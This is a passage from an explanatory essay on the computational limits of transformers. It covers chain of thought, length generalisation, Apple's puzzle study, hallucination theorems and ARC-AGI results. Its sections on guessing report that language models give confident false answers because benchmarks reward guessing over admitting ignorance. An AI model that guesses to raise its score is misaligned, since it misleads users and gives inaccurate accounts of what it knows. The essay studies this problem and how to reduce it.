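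Transformers can solve the cups problem once they have a linear number of steps. The problem is a regular language, which means that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve it by reading the input once. The cups need only 120 states, one for each order. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length, including sorting, matrix multiplication and most of what people would call efficient computation.

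Transformers can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, if the chain may be as long as necessary. Real models have limited room to write, just as real computers have limited memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual proof, in which the generated tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape. Older proofs used an idealised form of attention that selects the best-matching positions instead of blending all of them. In 2025, Hongjian Jiang, Michael Hahn, Georg Zetzsche and Anthony Lin proved the result for softmax attention, the kind that real models use. If the model has information about the relative positions of tokens, the result also holds for a restricted class of transformers that should be able to extend what they learn to longer inputs.

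These proofs refute the conclusion that fixed depth prevents language models from ever solving problems with many dependent steps. But they establish only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their analysis covers what transformers can express, not what transformers learn.

In Lee's experiments, Qwen3.8-27B solved 96 of 100 cases with two rearrangements when it could write intermediate steps, up from 3 when it could not. It made no mistakes in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, using about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement. It became less reliable on longer problems, getting every intermediate order right in 23 of 25 cases with 64 rearrangements, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256. None of these answers reached a length limit. The chain of thought had removed the formal obstacle, and the remaining failures look like the result of accumulated errors.

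Stronger models solved much longer problems. Lee also wrote documents in which pairs of people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, which is the cup problem with five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five 1,000-swap documents by reasoning without tools. Sonnet's median reasoning length was 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is roughly 30 tokens per swap, the linear growth one would expect if the model worked through the swaps in order. But four of the ten models solved none of the 1,000-swap documents. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, gave back the starting arrangement.

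### Predicting which tasks a transformer will extend

Theory has been more useful for the narrower question of whether a transformer that has learned a task on short inputs can also do it on longer ones. Researchers call this length generalisation. It is a good test of whether a model has learned a procedure or only something that happens to work on the lengths it has seen.

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can easily learn. The researchers tested this by training small transformers from scratch. The models generalised to longer inputs on tasks with short programs, such as sorting and copying a list without repeated items. They did much worse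 on parity, ordinary addition and copying lists with repeated items, for which no short RASP-L program seemed to exist.

The rule also suggested how to fix some of the failures. Ordinary addition is hard for a transformer because it has to line up digits that are far apart, and because a carry can travel from the last digit to the first. The researchers added markers that identified matching digits and had the model write the answer from right to left. A short program can solve this version of the task, and models with the same architecture generalised much better when trained on it.

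"Short program" is imprecise, so later work replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language built around counting. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier positions meet a condition and compare the totals. Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that, under an idealised training procedure, transformers generalise to longer inputs on a class of tasks based on this language. They also trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The theory largely predicted which tasks the transformers could still do on the longer inputs.

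Petty and colleagues tested these ideas over a much larger range. Their benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty, which they explain in terms of variables in a computer program:

- A variable gets a value and keeps it.
- New values can overwrite old ones.
- A variable can change by an amount that is added to its current value.
- Variables can swap values with one another, as the cups do.

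C-RASP covers the whole first level but only part of the second. The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Transformers did not learn the swaps properly even at the training lengths, roughly as the theory of shallow circuits predicts. They learned the first two levels at those lengths but did not generalize reliably to longer sequences. Accuracy began to fall either just past the training length or at about ten times that length, depending on how the model represented positions. The failure on the first level is a problem for the C-RASP theory, because C-RASP includes those tasks. As in the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, predictions that a task is hard were more reliable than predictions that it is easy.

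The same study included an alternative architecture, Gated DeltaNet, which updates a running memory as it reads. In theory, one version of it can express all four levels. This partly contradicts *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, in which Merrill and Sabharwal expected that any architecture parallel enough to train on a massive scale would probably have limits like the transformer's. When Petty and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet directly on StateBench, it generalised perfectly on the first three levels and learned the swaps at the training lengths. Although the architecture can express the swaps, ordinary pretraining did not teach them to Olmo-3-Hybrid, a language model with seven billion weights that combines this design with attention. It performed at chance on the swaps at every length.

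Pretrained models also did much better on sequences when they were written in the format of a well-known test of long texts than when they were written as operations on spreadsheet cells. The underlying problem was the same in both formats, so no result about depth could explain the difference.

### Counting the operations in a forward pass

Sikka and Sikka compare the N²·d operations of a forward pass with the number a task requires, without using circuit depth. They apply this argument to checking answers as well as finding them. If one agent claims that a route through a list of cities is the shortest, a second agent can't confirm it, because comparing all the possible routes would take far more operations than a forward pass provides.

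Counting operations is a poor way to identify what a forward pass cannot do. Sikka and Sikka's own example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps. Written out in a prompt, the two matrices contain 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. By this count, a single pass has more than enough operations. Matrix multiplication is also easy for shallow circuits, because every entry of the answer is a separate sum and a circuit can compute all of them at once. Tracking the cups through a thousand swaps, by contrast, requires only a thousand tiny updates, far fewer than the 109 billion operations that Sikka and Sikka counted for a 17-token prompt. But the updates have to happen in order, and running many operations in parallel does not help with that.

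Their bound also covers only one forward pass, and a model runs one for every token it writes. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the input, the total number of operations can exceed any fixed power of N, which is why the results on chain of thought cover every problem in P. Problems that need exponentially many steps remain infeasible on large inputs for models, as they are for people and ordinary computers.

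A worst-case count can also overstate how much computation a problem needs in practice. Specialised programs have found shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, and proved that they are the shortest, without checking every possible route. If an agent runs such a program, the required computation no longer has to happen inside the model, so the amount of computation in a forward pass is no longer the relevant limit.

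Lee also tested this division of labour on the room-swap documents. In a second set of runs, the model read each document in chunks and listed which two people swapped in each line, and ordinary code then applied the swaps. All seven models that Lee tested this way at every length solved every document, including four that had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could solve long documents either way, the median time for one fell from 136 seconds to about 10. The text was so regular that a few lines of pattern-matching code solved all the documents without a language model, taking a fraction of a millisecond for the longest ones. The method is more useful when a program can do the computing but cannot easily parse the text.

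Handing over the computation works if the model can turn the problem into exact steps, but everyday conversation often does not come in that form. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra answered 94.7% correctly on its own and 86.0% with the external record.

### From multiplication to Apple's puzzles

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied only 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers. They suggested that transformers solve problems that need many steps by matching parts of them to calculations seen in training, and that errors would compound as the problems grew.

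Raju and Netrapalli tested models on a task that likewise consists of many small operations, each using the result of the last. The models started with a number and repeatedly multiplied it by one number from a list and added another. Accuracy declined along the same kind of curve as when models reversed a list, which requires no such chain of calculations. This suggests that noise in attention can explain the decline even if the models can combine operations. The models also wrote a chain of thought, which gives them more computing power than the theory allows for a direct answer.

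The dispute became much better known in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, a game in which two colours of checkers must swap places along a line, a river crossing with a small boat and rules about who may be together, and a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Adding pieces makes each puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a simulator can check every move.

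The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but close to the size at which they failed, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same size.

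The theorems about transformers do not predict this collapse. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple procedure that makes one move at a time, so a model with a chain of thought can in principle follow it for as long as it has room to write. Critics of the study therefore looked for a simpler explanation.

One objection is that the answers were too long for the models' budget of 64,000 tokens. A puzzle with n disks requires 2ⁿ − 1 moves, at about ten tokens each, so a full solution fits for 12 disks but not for 13. The results for puzzles with 13 or more disks are therefore meaningless as a test of reasoning. But the token limit does not explain the failures at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves need only about 10,000 tokens.

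The scoring explains more, because a solution counted only if every move was right. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will solve 73% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. On a chart, that looks like a sudden loss of the ability to reason, even though the model is equally accurate on each move at every puzzle size. Raju and Netrapalli's curve, which fits such tasks better, has a similar steep drop. The need to get every move right may also be why giving the models the algorithm did not help. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the models probably knew the method already but had trouble carrying it out without a mistake.

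Another objection is that the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the study included such cases and marked the models as having failed. This is plainly an error in the test, but it doesn't affect the smaller river crossings, which do have solutions and are the hardest results to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost perfectly, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Neither depth nor the length of the answer can explain this. A river crossing requires searching for moves that don't lead to a dead end, and the Apple researchers thought the models might also have seen few examples of it in training.

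Apple's defenders consider these replies weak. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus points out that the most widely shared rebuttal, which raised both objections, was written by an AI as a joke and contained errors. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the boat. Marcus concluded that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". He also cites an experiment at Tufts University with robot-control models that combine vision, language and action. The better of two such models solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 34% of the time, and both failed with four blocks. A system that combined a neural network with a conventional planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four, though Marcus acknowledges that its designers built it for this purpose. The results support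 his case for combining the two methods, but they provide little evidence about language models that can write long chains of thought.

Later results have weakened the claim of a collapse, but the problem remains. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run showed that models can solve puzzles far larger than those on which the models Apple tested failed, if software divides up the work. Several models in Lee's tests followed 1,000 room swaps without that help. But Petty and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all fell to chance on the two harder levels of StateBench when the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

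Lee reran some of these models on StateBench and checked whether they had finished their answers, a question critics also raised about Apple's study. With a limit of 16,384 output tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 17 of 30 problems at the third level and got them all right. Its 13 wrong answers were all unfinished, so the score measured only the limit. GPT-6 Sol, however, finished 26 of 30 problems with swaps and got none of those 26 right. With four times as many tokens and a higher reasoning setting, it solved one of the 30. When it could write and run a program instead, it solved 27.

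## Whether false answers can be trained away

A finished answer can be false and still look exactly like a correct one, whereas an unfinished answer at least shows that something went wrong. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

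Some critics consider false answers a permanent feature of language models, and they can cite mathematical proofs that no training will remove them all. The central theorem is sound, but it relies on a property that language models share with every other computer program, and it does not establish how often false answers occur.

### A truth that contradicts every model

The original proof comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a program that answers every possible question, and they count any difference from the correct answer as a hallucination. Their method is diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

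1. List all the models, one per row, with a separate row for each stage of a model's training.
2. List all possible questions, one per column, and fill in every model's answers.
3. Read down the diagonal, taking model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2, and so on.
4. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer on the diagonal.

Model 1 is now wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. A small change makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. Suppose the correct answer to question 10 has to differ from the answers of all the first ten models, and the same rule applies to every other number. Then model 10 is wrong about question 10 and every question after it.

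None of these steps involves layers, attention or tokens, so the proof applies to a transformer, to whatever design replaces it, and to a pocket calculator. As an argument from architecture, it has a secure persistence premise, because future AI systems will still be computer programs. But this generality also means it cannot help a forecaster. It applied equally to the language models of 2019 and 2026, so it cannot explain any difference between them.

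The "correct" answers in the proof are also peculiar because, unlike the answers to ordinary factual questions, they are chosen to contradict the models' outputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) brings together several impossibility results, one of which uses the more natural question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could add a table of corrections and obtain the program that Turing showed to be impossible. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

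Mohsin and colleagues also give a diagonal proof of infinitely many errors, but it contains a mistake. Their formula for choosing which model to contradict, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so it selects each model only once rather than infinitely often. The version by Xu and colleagues does not have this problem.

The halting example works only if the model must always answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a useful model must answer some questions it has not seen in training, and that any such answer would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers. That is true, but users care about the actual correct answers. The theorem establishes that no program can answer every question correctly. A program can fail to answer correctly by stating a falsehood or by saying "I don't know", and only the falsehood is a hallucination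 in the ordinary sense.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from the 21st onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved that enough good training data can bring the probability of a wrong answer as close to zero as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. The diagonal proof still holds for the resulting model. The researchers assume that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that all the training answers are acceptable.

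The learning method in the proof is not a practical way to build an accurate model. It memorises question-and-answer pairs and relies on very long questions being rare. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10⁷¹ texts of 50 characters, and the theorem does not assume any patterns that would let a model infer one answer from another. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the method can require a huge amount of data. They aimed to show that diagonalization does not explain the errors people meet in practice, and the theorem does so. If a real model is often wrong, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithms.

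### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues do derive an error rate, by comparing the production of true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E plausible false statements, the model's verdict on a statement is "valid" when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues proved that

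rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classes as valid and the frequency of those statements in the kind of text it was trained on.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but a model that mistakes it for valid produces it with a probability above 1/E, which is twice 1/(2E). If a model misjudges 15% of the test, the false share of what it produces is at least about 30% minus the two corrections, V/E and δ. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining makes δ small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data.

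A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so each one has to be in the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing using Turing's idea that the share of items occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A model that has only been pretrained should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

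The bound is only approximate for small amounts of data. The theorem's formula subtracts about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but only about two with 100 million. For country capitals, which appear often in the data, the theorem gives no minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong.

Facts that appear once are therefore useful mainly for estimating how many facts do not appear at all. Models are also unreliable about facts that appear only a few times in their training data. Mohsin and colleagues cite measurements in which GPT-4's factual precision was below 40% for people whose Wikipedia pages have few readers and above 90% for people whose pages are very popular.

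This theory, too, is largely independent of architecture. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to any model that closely fits the distribution of its training text. It does not assume a transformer, and unlike LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, it does not depend on generating text one token at a time. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. As a counterexample to the claim that all models must hallucinate, they describe a system that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of δ. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

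Architecture does matter for a different source of error, which Kalai and colleagues call poor models. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only the words "out of". If both sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. This argument from architecture was sound, but it stopped applying when the architecture changed, because attention lets a transformer use the first word.

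Counting letters is a less clear-cut case. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. One likely reason is that the model receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and gave the correct answer, one.

### When guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

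Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is better than saying "I don't know" only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for an error | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0% |
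| 1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a model will score higher on average by guessing, even wildly, than by admitting it doesn't know. For example, if a model knows half the answers on a 100-question test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, its expected score is 55 if it guesses and 50 if it doesn't. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, guessing would lower its expected score to −80.

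On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini attempted nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai's team added an experiment with four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The scores imply that this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of all questions to about 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. But it also reduced the share of correct answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

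The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. This time the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty the researchers tried. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, even though each question stated the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so they were overconfident.

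These results show that the incentive to guess exists and that a developer can cut false answers substantially without changing the network. They do not show how much of the guessing in released models comes from that incentive, because nobody in the study trained models under both scoring rules and compared the results. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Avoiding false answers by declining can exclude valid ones too. Their 2025 paper reviews theoretical work on broad classes of languages, in which any model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to cover the full range of valid output.

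### A ceiling for each task

The impossibility proofs establish that failures must happen but not how many to expect. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a paper from July, tries to fill this gap with a "reliability ceiling" for each task:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the prompt and Y the desired output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output without the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If a task has eight equally likely outputs and the prompt always narrows them down to two, it removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is two thirds. A larger model cannot raise this ceiling, because processing a prompt does not add information to it.

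Majumdar attributes the remaining uncertainty partly to missing context that someone could supply, such as a document or a clearer request, and partly to matters of taste, which have no settled answer. Formal proofs and fully specified programs involve neither. Factual questions involve only missing context, so search and other tools can in principle close the gap completely. Only tasks like creative writing have a permanent ceiling below 100%, and few people would call a poor result in those tasks a hallucination.

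The theory assumes that a model learns about the missing context only from its prompt. This fits factual questions poorly, because a model also learns facts in training. If a person's birthday counts as missing context, the assumption fails for every model that has learned it. If the birthday counts as fixed, the question alone determines the answer and the ceiling is 100%, even if no model has seen that birthday. Either way, the ceiling does not predict how often a model gets birthdays wrong.

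The paper's other results need stronger assumptions. One resembles LeCun's argument and also assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier error. Another is a scaling law in which the scarcer of training data and model size limits improvement. The law assumes that certain statistical properties of the training tasks follow power laws.

Majumdar admits that the ceiling cannot be observed directly, so the evidence for it comes from benchmark scores. On most writing benchmarks, the best scores had levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that had levelled off were almost at 100%. Among factual benchmarks, top scores on SimpleQA were high and still differed between the leading models, but scores on the more ambiguous Natural Questions and QuAC had levelled off far below 100%. This pattern fits the theory, but mistakes in the answer keys could also keep scores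 below 100%.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing separately from knowledge. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In November, it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

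The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, gives a false answer to about 30% of all questions and declines about 20%. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives a false answer to 2% and declines 48%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless, so the rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

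A model's accuracy and its rate of guessing can change independently. *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, published by The Decoder when the test was new, reports that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of 40 models, at 53%. Yet it guessed on 88% of the questions it could not answer correctly, the same rate as the less accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.1 Opus was only 36% accurate, but its overall score implies a guessing rate of about 49%. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose strongly with model size, so a larger model may answer more questions correctly and still guess just as often on the rest.

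Guessing rates have since fallen sharply. When GPT-5.5 led the accuracy ranking with 57%, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest guessing rate, 17%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The rate for Google's models fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon in about a year. The test changed from 6,000 questions to 3,000 over that time, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

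If a feature common to all language models forced them to guess, none of them could have a low rate. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%, so such a feature can force at most that much guessing on this test. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% must come from differences between the two models. These could include details of their architecture, since neither company has published its full design. Training is the more likely explanation, given how much Kalai and colleagues reduced wrong answers with a simple consistency check and no change to the network. The models also ran at different effort settings, which may explain part of the difference.

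Some scoring rules have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its main index, and avoiding false answers a separate weight of 5%. If a model answers half the questions correctly and a quarter incorrectly, and declines the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess has more than about a two-thirds chance of being correct. If only accuracy counted, a guess with any chance of being correct would raise the expected score.

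However, a model with a guessing rate of 4% may still lack half the answers, and declining to answer does not supply them. The model needs more training data or a search tool. Each test question also covers only one checkable fact, while a biography or a legal brief contains dozens of claims. A model that declines a direct question about an obscure detail may still make up the same detail in a longer text.

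## New puzzles, and whether reasoning models are still the criticised architecture

A developer can fill a gap in a model's knowledge with more training data or a search tool, but neither contains the solution to a problem that nobody has seen before. Many critics argue that neural networks, including language models, only recombine what they have stored and fail when a task is really new. The AI researcher François Chollet turned this argument into a series of tests. Language models failed these tests for years but now score close to full marks. People disagree about whether the models that pass are still the kind of system the critics described.

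### A network that copies only even numbers

An early version of the argument concerns a network trained to copy binary numbers. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) takes the example from Marcus's 1998 work. The network trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, with pairs such as 0010 → 0010 and 1010 → 1010. People who see these pairs easily copy odd numbers too, but the network turns 1111 into 1110.

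The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which each input digit has its own connections to the next layer. Training adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it. Because the last input digit is always 0, its connections carry no signal and never change, and the network learns that the last output digit should always be 0. Adding more layers or making them larger does not help.

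Marcus concluded that such networks memorise their examples and interpolate between them, but generalise poorly beyond them. A rule like x + 0 = x holds for every number because x is a variable that can stand for any of them. Marcus therefore argued that reliable AI needs symbol manipulation, the explicit operations on variables used in ordinary computer programs. He predicted that systems that did not reason over structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model.

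The example is correct about multilayer perceptrons, but a different network solves it easily. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) trained several networks on the even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the odd ones. A simple network of the kind Marcus criticised had an average squared error of 0.99, while a convolutional network had an error of about 0.00003. The convolutional network applies the same weights at each digit, so what it learned about copying the first digit applied to the last. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position in a text, so the 1998 result does not carry over to it.

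The even numbers also fit more than one rule, including "copy the number" and "copy the number and make the last digit 0". As *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains, copying is only one of many possible mappings for a standard fully connected network. The failure therefore shows that the network and people generalise by different rules when several fit the evidence. This is a weakness in a system that has to learn from a few examples, but a developer can change which rule the network tends to learn by changing its design or training.

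In 2023, Joar Skalse used the copying example in a broader argument about language models. Skalse compared a model that memorises to a child who knows that anything times 0 is 0 and anything times 1 is itself, and so can answer many questions without understanding multiplication. GPT-3 could play chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, which suggested that it had absorbed many chess games without learning how to search. If language models mostly memorise, they should do well on tasks similar to their training data and hit a limit on others. Skalse considered it an open question whether they mostly memorise, and did not name a date or a task that would settle it.

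*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) made the argument much easier to test. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that nobody could practise for in advance. He wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC, and he expected a solution to come from software that searches for short programs. He also expected that a system that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he warned that these claims were speculative.

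### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets no credit unless every cell is right. The rules require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe a puzzle in which each row of a small grid contains one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. With ■ for grey and with red, yellow and green as example colours, it looks like this:

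```
Demonstration              New grid
· · ■       G G G          ■ · ·       ? ? ?
· ■ ·   →   Y Y Y          · · ■   →   ? ? ?
■ · ·       R R R          ■ · ·       ? ? ?
```

The answer is a red row, a green row and another red row. The next puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one helps little. ARC's designers also keep some puzzles private so that developers cannot train on the answers.

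### Scores on three versions of the test

For four years, language models made almost no progress on the original puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, even as they grew enormously. Contest entries built for the puzzles did much better, with the best reaching 55.5% by late 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, treated the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 to pay a person.

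ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules, so people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3% for o3. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, presses a few keys or clicks on a cell, and has to find out how the game works and how to win. To score a level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

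This strict scoring does not explain why the best model scored only 0.5% in March 2026. In games with five levels, a model could get that score by completing only the first and easiest level of each, using three to four times as many actions as the human player. The human score of 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person might well score less.

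ARC Prize now runs the games in two ways. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A setup adapted to each provider also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November results in two newsletter posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

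| Test | Model and date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 2020 | 0% |
| | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% |
| | o3, December 2024 | 75.7% (87.5% with more computation) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025 | 3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
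| | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |
| | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% standard |

ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for current models, so a low score at launch is not evidence of a lasting limit. How long scores stay low is more informative. They stayed low for five years on ARC-AGI-1, at most 20 months on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3.

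Some critics concluded more from the low scores than the scores justified. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* described the persistent difficulty of large neural models with ARC as "precisely what the present analysis predicts". The paper argues that the architecture of neural networks doesn't guarantee systematic reasoning, and that they reason systematically only with added techniques. But training may still produce an ability that the architecture doesn't guarantee, so this argument could not predict that the difficulty would last.

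### How new the puzzles were to the models

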